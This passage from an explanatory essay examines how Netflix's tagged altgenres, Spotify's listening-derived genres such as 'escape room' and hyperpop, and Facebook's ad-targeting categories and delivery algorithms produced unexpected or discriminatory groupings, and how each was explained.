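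The web addresses of the genre pages contained consecutive numbers, so Madrigal could collect the names with a script that tried each number. It ran for more than 20 hours and copied 76,897 names. Madrigal and Ian Bogost, a professor at Georgia Tech, then worked out the grammar of the names. A name can start with a region, followed by adjectives and a noun such as "dramas" or "westerns". The source of the story, the setting, the decade, the subject and an age range can follow the noun in that order, though no name uses all of them. Other names end with a person, as in "Time Travel Movies starring William Hartnell".

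Yellin told Madrigal that Netflix wanted to display names of no more than 50 characters, that the words had to make sense together, and that a "critical mass" of titles had to fit the description, at least in the company's extended DVD catalogue. The article gives no figure for the critical mass. No name had more than five descriptors, and names with two or three were much more common than names with four.

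A genre could exist even if Netflix had nothing in it to stream that day, because the streaming catalogue changed all the time. The names describe what taggers had found in a large library over several years, not what people were watching in January 2014.

Netflix also used the tags in recommendations without showing them. If a viewer liked action films with a lot of romance, Netflix could put more of those films in an ordinary action row. The visible names were valuable too. Netflix wrote in 2012 that it kept more subscribers when it placed the most personally tailored rows higher on the page.

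### The most common actor

At the end of the interview, Madrigal showed Yellin a chart of the actors with the most genres. Raymond Burr, who played the defence lawyer Perry Mason on television from 1957 to 1966, came first with 19. Bruce Willis came second. Barbara Hale, who played Mason's secretary, was seventh, ahead of Meryl Streep and Samuel L. Jackson.

The directors' chart was similarly surprising. *Netflix, Algorithms, and Hard Working Humans*, a 2014 post on a University of Waterloo blog about poetry and computing, notes that Christian I. Nyby II, who had directed Perry Mason films for television, ranked first and Woody Allen fourth.

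Yellin couldn't explain the result. The culture blog Dangerous Minds quoted the article's description of it as "inexplicable with human logic". Yellin's general answer, which the Waterloo post reproduces, was that adding complexity to a machine also adds serendipity that nobody could have imagined, so "Perry Mason is going to happen". He called such results "ghosts in the machine" and said that Netflix sometimes regarded them as bugs and sometimes as features.

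In a radio version of the story, Madrigal (2014) described the Burr phenomenon as "the eye of software staring into the American soul".

Yellin's bafflement is weak evidence that the result had no explanation. He was responding on the spot to an outsider's chart, and he may never have had a reason to count genres by actor. Netflix had the tags, rules and titles behind each genre name, so an engineer could have checked which films were in "Cerebral Mysteries starring Raymond Burr".

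### Eighteen names from one pattern

Netflix has never confirmed an explanation, but the 19 names, which Dangerous Minds printed in full, suggest one. Four cover Burr's movies, dramas, mysteries and thrillers, and two more add "Suspenseful" to the movies and dramas. Another twelve repeat those six names, once with "Cerebral" in front and once with "Understated". The nineteenth is "Murder Mysteries starring Raymond Burr".

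The rules would produce this pattern for an actor who had made many very similar films, as Burr had. NBC broadcast 30 Perry Mason television films between December 1985 and April 1995. Burr starred in the first 26, the last of which NBC showed after his death in 1993. In the remaining four, other lawyers stood in for Mason. Hale appeared in all 30, though only briefly in the last. Nyby directed 18 of them. The plots are much alike. Somebody dies, the police arrest the wrong person, and Mason or his stand-in takes the case.

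Similar films produce many genres because the same narrow descriptions fit several of them. If a genre needs at least three films, an actor who has made two comedies, two westerns and two suspenseful dramas gets only the genre "Movies starring" that actor, because no narrower description fits three of the six.

Another actor has also made six films, but taggers have marked all of them as suspenseful and as dramas, mysteries and thrillers. They have also called three of the films cerebral and the other three understated. Six genre names include neither "cerebral" nor "understated", and each fits all six films. Another twelve include one of those words, and each fits three films. All 18 names qualify as genres for this actor, while the first actor has only one genre with the same number of films.

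The same reasoning can be written more generally. Let $n(S)$ be the number of an actor's films that have every tag in the set $S$, and let $m$ be the critical mass. The program creates a genre for $S$ if the grammar allows the name and

$$n(S)\ge m.$$

Adding a tag to a description can never increase the number of films that fit it. If $S$ is part of a longer description $T$, then

$$n(S)\ge n(T).$$

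If "Understated Suspenseful Dramas starring Raymond Burr" has enough films, "Understated Dramas", "Suspenseful Dramas" and "Dramas" must have enough too, because they include the same films. One group of similar films can therefore add many names at once. Burr's list is consistent with this, since it includes all the shorter versions.

The reconstruction would need six suitable films if the critical mass were three, as in the example, or about 20 if it were ten. The 26 films therefore don't all need to have identical tags.

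One gap in the list suggests that the tags did vary between taggers. No name contains both "cerebral" and "understated", although "Cerebral Understated Dramas starring Raymond Burr" would fit the display at 49 characters. Either the grammar didn't allow the two words together or too few films had both tags, perhaps because different taggers chose different words for much the same quality. The grammar probably explains why there are no "Suspenseful Mysteries" or "Suspenseful Thrillers", since the adjective adds little to those nouns.

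George Carlin and Gene Autry, third and ninth on the actors' chart, also fit the explanation because each made many titles of one kind. Carlin made a long series of stand-up comedy specials, and Autry starred in dozens of westerns as a singing cowboy. Nyby's place at the top of the directors' chart is stronger evidence because it points specifically to the later television films, which he directed. If the original series had been responsible for Burr's genres, there would be no reason for him to come first.

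### Checking the tags

Netflix's tags for three *Perry Mason* films partly support the reconstruction. The page for *The Case of the Defiant Daughter* (1990) includes "cerebral", "suspenseful", "mystery" and "drama". The pages for *The Case of the Ruthless Reporter* (1991) and *The Case of the Sinister Spirit* (1987) include the last three tags but not "cerebral". None of the three pages includes "understated" or "thriller".

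These pages are more recent than Madrigal's list, and Netflix may show only some of a film's tags. They support the idea that taggers described the films in similar terms, but they can't establish that enough films were cerebral or understated in 2014. All three films have the tag "courtroom", but Burr's 19 names don't include "Courtroom Dramas". Netflix may have added the tag later, or the rules may not have combined it with actors' names.

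The television films also came out on DVD too late to supply Yellin's critical mass if it counted only DVDs. The first set went on sale on December 31, 2013, two days before *The Atlantic* published the article. The reconstruction therefore works only if the count included streaming titles. Netflix carried the films at some point, since a reviewer at Great Detectives considered watching the four without Burr before they left the service. Nyby's ranking suggests that the films were already in the database when Madrigal copied the names.

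The limits may also have been looser than Yellin described. "Understated Suspenseful Dramas starring Raymond Burr" has 52 characters, two more than the stated maximum.

### What Barbara Hale's genres should look like

Hale is the best test of the explanation, because she was in every film Burr was in and four more. Her name has the same number of letters as Burr's, so the limit on length would affect both equally. If the television films produced all of Burr's genres, and the rules treated the two stars alike, Hale should have at least 19 genres. But she ranked seventh, so she had fewer unless the top seven actors were all tied at 19.

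The simplest version of the reconstruction is therefore probably wrong about something, most likely because Burr's other work added a few genres. He played the menacing neighbour in *Rear Window* and appeared in many crime films before he became Perry Mason. If the television films rarely had the tag "thriller", as the three Netflix pages suggest, Burr's three thriller genres could have come from those older films. Without those three genres, Hale would have 16, which would fit seventh place if the five actors between her and Burr had between 16 and 19.

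If the television films explain Hale's place on the chart, her genres should be mostly mysteries and suspenseful dramas, in plain, cerebral and understated versions, with the thrillers missing. If her genres are mostly westerns, which she also made, the television films do not explain her place.

Anyone with Madrigal's original file could check this quickly, but the public lists of Netflix's genre codes are less complete. *Netflix Secret Codes Updated November 2024*, from What's New on Netflix, has 28,296 codes, including one for "Movies starring Raymond Burr". It has none for "Movies starring Barbara Hale", but it also has none for "Movies starring Clint Eastwood", who was eighth on Madrigal's chart, so Hale's absence probably means only that the list is incomplete.

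William R. Moses played Mason's assistant in the last 21 films but isn't among the nine leading actors that Dangerous Minds listed. A rule that credited all cast members equally would probably have put him close to Hale. The Netflix pages for the 1990 and 1991 films list three stars, with Burr and Hale first, and include Moses only in the longer cast list. If the genre rules used the shorter list, that would explain why he is missing.

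### Did viewers love Perry Mason?

In 2014, some bloggers tried to explain the puzzle by Perry Mason's appeal to viewers, and Sherman summarizes two of their ideas in *Masonry*. A writer at the blog Obsidian Wings suggested that the show filled a gap in the market because it was cerebral and understated instead of romantic, sexy or violent, and because it appealed to older people whom Hollywood neglected. A writer at the blog Slacktivist wondered whether people liked Mason for defending the accused, when most crime dramas sided with the police or the prosecution.

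Both ideas may be true of Perry Mason's fans, but neither explains the number of genres. Under the rules Yellin described, a genre exists when enough titles fit it, regardless of how many people watch them. A forgotten actor with 26 similar films could have more genres than a star with ten popular films. Some later retellings went further and wrongly described Madrigal's count as a survey in which Netflix users had chosen Burr as their favourite actor.

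The films' popularity probably mattered earlier, when NBC first broadcast them. *Perry Mason Returns*, the first of them, had the second-highest ratings of any American television film in the 1985–86 season, and NBC is unlikely to have made 29 more without an audience. That audience, which watched NBC in the 1980s and 1990s rather than Netflix in 2014, explains why Netflix had so many similar films to tag.

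The Waterloo post also rejected the idea of a hidden nation of Burr enthusiasts. It argued that the output of Netflix's system reflected the thinking behind the training document and the algorithm, and that the surprising results followed logically from how people had chosen to describe films. This is close to the reconstruction, although the post doesn't work through Burr's 19 names. Its earlier claim that the reasons for such surprises are "necessarily unknown" is too strong. Yellin didn't know the reasons during an interview, but an engineer with the tags could have counted the films.

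Yellin also overstates the difficulty when he appeals to complexity. The grammar was simple enough for two outsiders to reproduce much of it, but nobody could predict all 76,897 results from the rules alone, because the results also depended on which films were in the library. The program could create "Understated Thrillers starring Raymond Burr" without anyone writing that name, so the name was unspecified. Burr's first place was also unanticipated, but if the reconstruction is right, it was unexplained only because nobody had checked.

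### Taste communities

If there really had been a large group of Burr enthusiasts, viewing records would have been the place to look for them. In 2017 Netflix reported that it had sorted its members into roughly 1,300 "taste communities" based only on their viewing. It grouped members who had watched similar things, regardless of how taggers had described those things.

A surprise in one of these communities would be harder to explain than Burr's genres. If the members of one community watched both Perry Mason films and professional wrestling, an engineer could list the members and everything they had watched, but would have no grammar or critical mass of tagged films to explain the combination. The engineer would have to look for a reason among the members, as with the film groupings that puzzled Netflix Prize contestants in 2008.

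An altgenre and a taste community could also group the same films differently without either being wrong. Two mysteries with identical tags might have different audiences, perhaps because one has a famous star. A costume drama and a cookery programme might share an audience with almost no tags in common. Tags record what taggers noticed about each title, while viewing records can reflect things no tagger wrote down, such as who was in the room.

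Netflix still uses named genres, and people still write some of them. Netflix said in 2025 that its genre codes date from the years when it only rented out DVDs, and that it adds new ones whenever its staff have an idea. Michael Raphan, a curation strategist at the company, gave the example of a conversation with a colleague about the spy series *The Recruit*.

Netflix's account of how a recommender represents taste has become more mathematical. In the billion-parameter model that its engineers described in 2026, human annotations are only one of several inputs to a title's vector. If those annotations include a tag such as "cerebral", the tag may still influence which Perry Mason film a member sees. But how much it does depends on weights the model learned in training, so an engineer could no longer work out the tag's influence by counting the films that have it.

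## Spotify's "escape room": a listening pattern that had to be given a name

Netflix took its genre names from tags and its taste communities from viewing records. Spotify's genres combined the two approaches. Programs found groups of artists in listening data, and then a person listened to the music, decided whether the group made sense and looked for a name. Glenn McDonald, an engineer whose title was "data alchemist", ran this work for about ten years.

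McDonald began it at The Echo Nest, a music data company that Spotify bought in 2014. WBUR (2014) reported that the company had analysed about 200 million songs and searched millions of web pages for the words people used about music. Those words made poor genres. McDonald explains in Chartmetric's *Figures In Music* (2024) that people write "rock" in articles about Rihanna, but someone who says "rock" and means The Who doesn't want to hear her. So the team built its genres around artists, and the list grew from 12 to 100 and then to 400.

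### Shared listeners

McDonald has not published his formulas, and he blames confidentiality clauses for that. In *We Will Know Ourselves by Our Love* (2024), a post on his own website, he does write that simple methods can always beat complicated ones because they are easier to evaluate and improve. The basic idea is certainly simple. Suppose a service has a million listeners, of whom 10,000 play artist A and 20,000 play artist B. If the two audiences were unrelated, about 200 people would play both. If 3,000 people do, the overlap is 15 times what chance would produce. With $N$ listeners in all, $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the two artists and $n_{AB}$ for both, the ratio is

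$$\frac{N\,n_{AB}}{n_A\,n_B}.$$

A set of artists who all have high ratios with one another is a candidate for a genre.

A cluster of artists is only a candidate genre, because audiences overlap for many reasons. McDonald told the newsletter Can't Get Much Higher that his tools sometimes turned up a cluster that was just the artists on a single film soundtrack. The numbers for such a cluster can look as good as those for samba, so he had to listen to the music to tell them apart.

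Acoustic measurements supplied a second kind of evidence. Paper (2020) lists some of them, including tempo, duration and vaguer qualities such as "color" and "modernity". The programs usually picked artists who suited a cluster first, then those artists' most suitable songs. Sound alone would have missed some distinctions that listeners care about. McDonald's example is Bulgarian and Romanian hip-hop, which may sound alike but have almost entirely different audiences. Estonian trap and Estonian hip-hop share much of their audience, so listening data did not separate them well, and someone sorted 80 rappers by hand.

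McDonald published the results on a website called Every Noise at Once, a map of genre names that play a sample when clicked. Genres sound more organic toward the bottom, more mechanical toward the top, denser toward the left and bouncier toward the right. WBUR counted more than 1,100 genres in May 2014, and FlowingData's *Graphing all the music* (2016) gave 1,491. The total had reached 3,311 by August 2019, according to The Loop's *Scatter plot of every music genre, interactive, with playlists* (2019), and was 6,291 in November 2023, according to Third Bridge Creative's *Glenn McDonald on the Magic Power of Music and Data*. Some of this growth came from new styles and new countries, and some from dividing old genres more finely, as with deep house, deeper house and "more deeper house".

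Spotify used the genres in playlists and in its yearly summaries for listeners, and later as one of the inputs to Daylist, a personal playlist that changes every few hours. McDonald also wanted each artist's page to show related genres, but in ten years he never persuaded the company to add them.

### A genre called escape room

In December 2016 the music writer Cherie Hu received Spotify's annual email about her listening. Four of her top five genres were kinds of indie music, and the fifth was "escape room". In *Spotify Has a Genre Called "Escape Room." What the Hell is That?*, Cross quotes Hu as saying that escape room is not a genre. She knew the phrase from online puzzle games.

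McDonald told Hu that the genre came from collective listening patterns and that he had invented the name because he couldn't find an existing one. The FADER's *Here's what the "escape room" genre on your Spotify Unwrapped encompasses* (2020) reprints his description of the cluster as a combination of underground trap (a style of hip-hop), indie electronic music, activist hip-hop and the exaggerated pop of the British label PC Music. The name suggested escaping from trap, as well as the excitement, puzzle-solving and "indoorness" of a real escape room. In another interview, quoted by Paper, McDonald said the music was connected to trap but closer to experimental indie R&B and pop, and that it felt as if it was "solving and creating puzzles".

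Many more people came across the name in December 2020, when Spotify's summary, by then called Wrapped, was shared widely on social media. Spotify had 5,071 genres at the time, and the summary did not explain them, so magazines did, with help from McDonald's map. The FADER and Junkee's *What The Hell Is 'Escape Room'* each named ten escape room artists, but only Charli XCX was on both lists. The FADER's list included Death Grips and Vince Staples, while Junkee's included Lizzo and Janelle Monáe. The cluster was evidently big and varied, and a reader's idea of it would depend heavily on which ten names they saw first.

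McDonald knew more about this cluster than the Netflix Prize contestants knew about their list with the wrestling video. He could name its members, identify the shared listeners that linked them, play the songs and describe what he heard. But he had not predicted the cluster. In *Metropopolis* (2014), another post on his site, McDonald wrote that Spotify's data revealed clusters that nobody would otherwise have isolated or thought to name. Reading the code would not have helped him predict it, because the same program would have produced different genres from different listeners.

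His explanation is also less complete than the one for Raymond Burr's genres. Counting the tagged films leaves little to explain about Burr. Counting shared listeners shows that fans of Vince Staples also play Charli XCX more than chance would predict, but it doesn't show why. They might like the same sounds, read the same reviews or be about the same age. McDonald offered "solving and creating puzzles" only as an impression of the music.

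### Found or made

Rocknerd's *On "data-driven" discovered genres, artistic conversations and faces in clouds* (2017) expresses scepticism about such genres by comparing them to faces in clouds. People see those faces because they are good at seeing faces, and an experienced critic can probably find a "vibe" in almost any fifty artists.

This objection is stronger against the description than against the cluster. The overlap between audiences would be in the records even if nobody had looked at them, but the puzzle-like quality might not be in the music. A listening test could check. An engineer could mix escape room songs with equally popular songs from outside the cluster, give people McDonald's description and ask them to sort the songs. If they did no better than chance, the audience would still be real, but the quality McDonald described would be imagined.

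Kill the DJ quotes McDonald saying in 2018 that a cluster of listening makes a genre "a real thing", even if he made up the name. In practice he was stricter, and threw out the soundtrack clusters even though they were clusters of listening too. A genre on his list needed overlapping listeners and also had to make sense to someone who knew the music.

How much a person contributed varied a lot by genre. Samba had a name long before Spotify, so the programs only had to track it. The programs also found a cluster of rousing folk-pop bands like Mumford & Sons, which McDonald named "stomp and holler".

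The name "piano rock" changed which bands the genre included. The acoustic measurements could not identify individual instruments, so the programs filled the genre with rock bands that had pianos and similar bands that had none. McDonald considered renaming it "post-maudlin rock" but instead kept the name and removed the bands that didn't fit. Anyone who later studied the list would have found that the bands on it used pianos, and might have concluded that the system had learned to detect them.

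Metropopolis, which Spotify declared the breakout genre of 2014, was closer to a personal invention. McDonald noticed that about half of a computer-made playlist of indie electronic music sounded like the bands Chairlift and Chvrches, and he wanted a genre for that half. Programs suggested artists, and he listened to each one before adding it. "The computers can't hear it yet," he wrote, but he expected that more acoustic measurements would eventually let a program draw the same boundary. He may have been right, but until then his own listening was the only evidence for it.

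McDonald said that escape room came from listening patterns, which makes it more like stomp and holler than metropopolis. Somebody still had to decide how much overlap was enough and how many artists made a genre. The Pudding's *You should look at this chart about music genres* (2023) notes that Spotify dropped "latin" in late 2022 because it overlapped with other genres, even though people were still listening to the music.

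Escape room's listeners in 2016 seem better described as an audience than as a community. McDonald defines a genre as a community of artists, listeners or practice, and usually some combination of the three. Escape room's artists shared listeners, but those listeners had no way of knowing it, and no artist had claimed the name.

### Hyperpop

The word "hyperpop" came from music critics, who used "hyper-pop" for PC Music's releases in the label's early days. McDonald first saw the term in 2014 but added it to Spotify's database only in 2018, when enough artists had gathered around what he called an "ebullient electro-maximalism". Dandridge-Lemco tells the story in a November 2020 *New York Times* article, *How Hyperpop, a small Spotify playlist, grew into a big deal*.

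In 2019 the duo 100 gecs became popular online, and Lizzy Szabo, an editor at Spotify, looked for similar artists. Szabo and her colleagues found "hyperpop" in McDonald's data and started a playlist with that name in August. She told Vice's *This is hyperpop* that they chose it because it seemed the most all-encompassing term. (Michigan Public's *Anatomy of a microgenre* (2025) credits McDonald with the playlist, but Szabo was its lead curator and described how it began.)

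In July 2020, 100 gecs guest-edited the playlist and added dozens of little-known artists from SoundCloud and Discord. One was Quinn, a 15-year-old from Virginia then known as osquinn, whose song "Bad Idea" soon had over a million streams. The playlist had only about 120,000 subscribers, but they were unusually likely to save its songs. When A. G. Cook, the founder of PC Music, guest-edited it in September, he added 50 songs, including some by Kate Bush and J Dilla, and pushed many of the regulars down the list. Quinn was angry because some of those regulars were living on the income.

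A place on the playlist was therefore worth money. Quinn told a podcast from the broadcaster KQED that everybody wanted to get on the playlist once they saw it was possible, and that artists felt pressure to keep making the same kind of music to stay on it. Kieran Press-Reynolds, a critic who has followed the scene closely, said on the same podcast that newcomers were told to imitate the playlist because it was fashionable. He called this a feedback loop that watered the music down.

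Others moved away from the label. The singer glaive, who was also on the playlist, said people called his straightforward pop songs hyperpop because of who his friends were. Some younger artists preferred "digicore", which the curator of SoundCloud's digicore playlist defined partly as not being hyperpop. Laura Les of 100 gecs, however, became more comfortable with the word "hyperpop" as its meaning widened.

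This testimony comes from a few people, and none of it measures how much the music changed. The Discord groups existed before Spotify's editors found them, and the pandemic gave teenagers a lot of time to make songs. Some of what happened to hyperpop would probably have happened without the playlist. The evidence is strongest for the income, which gave young musicians an obvious reason to care how Spotify's editors defined hyperpop.

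### What a published label does to the data

A playlist can also strengthen a category without any musician changing anything. Suppose two artists each have 10,000 listeners out of a million, and the audiences are unrelated, so about 100 people play both. Spotify then puts the two artists on the same playlist, and 5,000 subscribers who had played neither now play both.

| | Before the playlist | After the playlist |
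|---|---|---|
| Listeners of each artist | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Listeners of both, if unrelated | 100 | 225 |
| Actual listeners of both | 100 | 5,100 |
| Ratio to chance | 1 | about 23 |

A program that looked for genres in the new data would find strong evidence that the two artists belong together, but all of that evidence would come from the decision to put them on the same playlist. An engineer could exclude plays that started on the playlist, but it would be harder to exclude later plays by people who discovered both artists there and then searched for them by name.

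The philosopher Ian Hacking described a different kind of feedback, which he called the looping effect. In essays including "Making Up People" (1986) and "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995), he argued that people, unlike quarks, can learn how others classify them and change in response. The old description then fits them less well, the experts revise it, and the process starts again. One of his main examples was multiple personality, where patients showed more and more personalities as the diagnosis spread.

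A recording, like a quark, isn't changed by its label. "Bad Idea" sounds the same whatever Spotify calls it, but Quinn could learn of the label, dislike it and make her next song differently. Hyperpop went through most of Hacking's loop, since artists imitated or rejected the label and its meaning shifted as they did. The feedback in the table doesn't require listeners to know the label, because the subscribers could play both artists without noticing the playlist's name.

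Escape room also had a playlist, so the simpler feedback could have affected it, but there is little sign of looping. Listeners who found the name in Wrapped were mostly baffled or amused. Paper wrote in 2020 that none of the genres McDonald had named in this way had entered ordinary speech. By October 2023 escape room was Spotify's 260th most-streamed genre, according to The Pudding, whose writer admired the database but called its terms "technically accurate, colloquially useless". Escape room started with an audience and a name that was a joke about trap, whereas hyperpop had a name that critics already used, musicians who already knew one another and editors who promoted it.

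### After the data alchemist

Spotify laid McDonald off in December 2023, along with about 1,500 other employees. He lost access to the company's data, so Every Noise at Once stopped updating. Two months later, he wrote that Spotify still had his code and some of the people who had worked on genres, and could keep the system running cheaply, but he doubted anyone would improve it.

McDonald was more worried about what would replace it. In *bemused complicated partial credit layoff friday morning* (2024) he went through his own Daylist, which drew on machine-learned descriptions as well as his genres. A mix labelled "Japanese Metal" was mostly Japanese but only occasionally metal. One labelled "Laptop" opened with the death metal band Morbid Angel. McDonald admitted that his genre system had made mistakes too, but said it used "intelligible math", so he could find out why a mistake had happened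 and prevent it from happening again. He argued that engineers can still see when machine learning gets something wrong, but usually find the error hard to correct and harder to prevent.

McDonald had just lost his job, and he gave no error rates for either system, but his distinction is still useful. If an overlap ratio puts a band in the wrong genre, an engineer can look up the listeners who caused it, whereas a learned description of "laptop" may have no single number to look up.

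In 2024, Wrapped left out top genres and gave listeners monthly phases with names that The Ticker's *Spotify Wrapped leaves many disappointed* described as "word salad". Many users blamed McDonald's departure, but that was a guess. *Spotify users lamented Wrapped in 2024* (Lozo, 2025) reported that top genres returned a year later, though it is less clear whether they were the same genres. The host of the podcast The Power of Music Thinking wrote in the notes to its interview with McDonald, *Every Noise at Once with Glenn McDonald*, that Spotify now uses a different taxonomy, but gave no source.

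Several of the newer labels come from predefined rules. In 2025, Wrapped gave each listener a "listening age", which Michigan Public's *How old is your music taste?* (2025) explains as the era of music that a person played more than their peers did. A 25-year-old might be surprised to get a listening age of 70, but Spotify's engineers had specified the category before they looked at anyone's data.

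The same edition included written reports on up to five remarkable days in a listener's year. Spotify's *Inside the Archive*, published in March 2026, explains that engineers wrote rules for finding the days, such as the one with the most new artists or the one furthest from the listener's usual taste. A language model then turned the records for each day into a short story, producing about 1.4 billion stories. People could not read that many, so larger models graded a random sample of about 165,000.

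The grading turned up reports that gave the wrong number of newly discovered artists. Engineers traced the mistake to a time-zone bug that sometimes selected the wrong day, so the language model wrote a convincing story about that day instead. They fixed the bug and replaced the affected reports. The mistake fits McDonald's argument, because the fault was in ordinary code that a person could read.

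The 2026 edition, released in December, sorts listeners into six types called "Sound Statuses", according to Engadget's *Spotify Wrapped 2026 will reveal an 'Audio Twin'* (2026). It also matches each person's listening to a place and an invented book title, and still includes top genres. The Audio Twin feature pairs a listener with an anonymous stranger in another part of the world who has similar taste, then recommends one of the stranger's favourite songs. Finding the twin requires comparing listening records, much like the comparison that produced escape room, but Spotify doesn't have to name what the two people have in common.

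## Facebook advertising: hateful interests and hidden demographics

Facebook (now Meta) sold advertisers access to groups of its users. Unlike Spotify's listeners, these advertisers needed names for the groups they wanted, which they could find by typing a word and choosing from the headings that came up. Software produced the headings, and nobody at Facebook had read all of them.

### Headings copied from profiles

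In September 2017 reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, followed up a tip that Facebook let advertisers target a category called "Jew hater". They found it, with an audience of 2,274 people. ProPublica's *Facebook Enabled Advertisers to Reach Jew Haters* describes how they then tried to buy an advert. Facebook's system rejected the audience as too small and suggested adding "Second Amendment", which would have raised it to 119,000. The reporters instead added three more hateful categories that appeared when they typed "jew h" and "Hitler". These had hardly any members, so the reporters kept adding larger groups until the system accepted the order.

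| Heading | People |
|---|---|
| Jew hater | 2,274 |
| How to burn jews | 2 |
| History of "why jews ruin the world" | 1 |
| Hitler did nothing wrong | 15 |
| German Schutzstaffel (the SS) | 3,194 |
| Nazi Party | 2,449 |
| National Democratic Party of Germany | 194,600 |

Facebook approved the advert within 15 minutes. ProPublica bought two more that combined "Jew hater" with other terms. The three adverts cost $30 in total, promoted ordinary ProPublica posts, and reached 5,897 people, who clicked 101 times. ProPublica couldn't tell how many of those people came from the hateful categories. The far-right German party accounted for about 96 per cent of the first advert's possible audience, so most of the people that advert reached may have been included because of the party.

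The headings came from users' profiles, where people could type anything they liked in the spaces for education and employer. If someone typed "nursing" as a field of study, software added that person to an audience called "nursing" and offered the audience to advertisers. It did the same for someone who typed "How to burn jews". Facebook's *Updates to Our Ad Targeting* (2017) confirmed that a small percentage of users had entered offensive answers and that these had become audiences. DW's *Facebook says sorry for anti-Semitic ads* (2017) reported that the company blamed algorithms, but the algorithms had worked as designed by copying text from profiles into the list of audiences.

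Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, took responsibility in a public post. She wrote that the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way" (quoted in Marketing-Interactive). She said the phrases were so rare that Facebook learned of them only from ProPublica. She called it "a fail on our part" (quoted in Jenkins, 2017, *Read Sheryl Sandberg's Full Letter Addressing Facebook's 'Jew-Haters' Ad Scandal*).

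Facebook had therefore not specified the hateful headings and, by Sandberg's account, had not anticipated them. They were soon explained, because anyone who knew that profile entries became headings could work out the cause from one example.

Sandberg's account is believable for these phrases, but the general problem was easy to foresee, since some people will always type offensive things into an open text box. Reading the list would also have been practical. Dunn (2017), in *Self-Reported Targeting*, wrote for Facebook that the company had removed more than 3 million such terms and was restoring about 5,000 common ones, such as "nurse", after human review. At five seconds per term, one person could read 3 million terms in about two working years, and a search for a few obvious words would have taken minutes.

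When Facebook's system approved ProPublica's first advert, it displayed "Jew hater" as "Antysemityzm", the Polish word for antisemitism. Some part of the software had apparently already linked the phrase to its meaning, but this didn't stop the approval.

Facebook first deleted the ad categories that ProPublica had asked about. The magazine Slate then found others, including "Kill Muslim Radicals" and "Ku-Klux-Klan", according to ProPublica's *Facebook Moves to Prevent Advertisers From Targeting Haters*. Facebook then withdrew all audiences based on what users had typed about their education and jobs, and promised that people would check new categories.

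Facebook's system may have suggested "Second Amendment" because it had found a correlation between enthusiasm for guns and antisemitism, as ProPublica presumed, or it may have suggested that heading to anyone whose audience was too small. The reporters could have checked by first entering a few harmless headings with equally small audiences. If the suggestion did come from a correlation, Facebook's software was relating groups of users in ways that no list of headings would reveal.

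### From the chosen audience to the actual one

An advertiser's choice of headings only determines who may see an advert. The budget rarely covers all of those people, so Facebook decides which of them actually see it. Each time it has space on someone's screen, it holds an automatic auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advert's value in the auction:

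$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a given person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Facebook's advertising system is therefore a recommender system for adverts.

Suppose a sawmill bids $2 per click and quality scores don't affect the auction. The model predicts a 2 per cent chance of a click from one user and 1.5 per cent from another, so the advert is worth 4 cents in the first auction and 3 cents in the second. If the best rival advert is worth 3.5 cents in both, the first user sees the sawmill's advert and the second doesn't. Rival bids vary in practice, so real results are less extreme, but an auction can turn a modest difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees an advert. The users who see the sawmill's advert form an emergent category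 that no advertiser could look up.

To find out who ends up in such groups, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts. They ran the adverts at the same time, with the same budget and targeting, and changed only the content and the linked page. The adverts competed against the same rivals for the same people, so a difference between their audiences should come from how Facebook's system handled the content.

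Facebook told advertisers the gender of the people they reached and where those people saw the advert, but not their race, so the researchers used location as a proxy for race. North Carolina publishes its voter records, which include names, addresses and usually race. The researchers uploaded about 900,000 white voters from the areas around Wilmington and Raleigh, and about 892,000 Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. They then counted viewers in Raleigh, for example, as white and viewers in Charlotte as Black. They couldn't estimate race for the roughly 10 per cent of delivery that fell outside the chosen areas.

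The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job for 24 hours, with five different pictures for each. They had not requested an audience of any particular gender or race, but the adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent men and 72 per cent white. The audience was 85 per cent women for supermarket cashier jobs, 75 per cent Black for taxi driver jobs, and more than 65 per cent women and more than 75 per cent Black for janitor jobs.

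The racial figures are less certain than the gender figures. If people in Charlotte were more interested in taxi jobs than people in Raleigh, whatever their race, this method would show a racial difference. Ali and colleagues didn't guard against this for the job adverts, but they did in a separate test of housing adverts. They ran each housing advert twice, swapping Black and white voters between the two sets of areas, and the estimated Black share of the audience still ranged from 51 to 72 per cent.

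### Prices, clicks and invisible pictures

Price is one possible cause of such skews. Earlier researchers had found that adverts for careers in science reached more men than women, and suggested that women cost more to reach because more advertisers wanted them. Ali and colleagues confirmed that budget affects who sees an advert. When they ran one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50, its audience was more than 55 per cent men at the lowest budget and less than 45 per cent men at the highest. But the job adverts all had the same budget, so price alone can't explain why adverts for lumber jobs and cashier jobs reached different people.

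Another possibility is that Facebook was only responding to early clicks. The researchers tested this with adverts for bodybuilding and cosmetics, which had reached mostly men and mostly women respectively. After about six and a half hours they swapped the adverts' pictures. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, although their click rates had not changed significantly.

Ali and colleagues also made pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that anyone who saw the advert saw a white square. Among all American users, the audience was still about 60 per cent men for stereotypically masculine pictures and about 45 per cent men for feminine ones. People can't respond differently to identical white squares, so software must have classified the image files and steered the adverts accordingly. The researchers could not see how the classifier worked or what else affected delivery.

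Facebook's predictions may have been accurate. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists real differences in how often groups respond to an advert as one cause of skew, and notes that delivering the advert equally would then reduce the number of responses. Few people would object to this skew for a country music album, but a skewed advert for a sawmill job may never reach a woman who wants the work. She then can't click on it, so her interest may never appear in the data that Facebook uses for its next prediction.

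When the US housing department accused Facebook of discrimination in 2019, the company replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played a part. In an earlier case, it had argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The experiments contradict this argument, because the advertisers made the same choices each time but reached very different audiences.

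### An audience tool without gender

In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, and agreed to change a tool called Lookalike Audiences. Advertisers could upload a list of customers, and the tool would find other users with "common qualities". Facebook promised a separate version for housing, job and credit adverts, called Special Ad Audiences, which would ignore profile fields including age, gender, political views, school and ZIP code.

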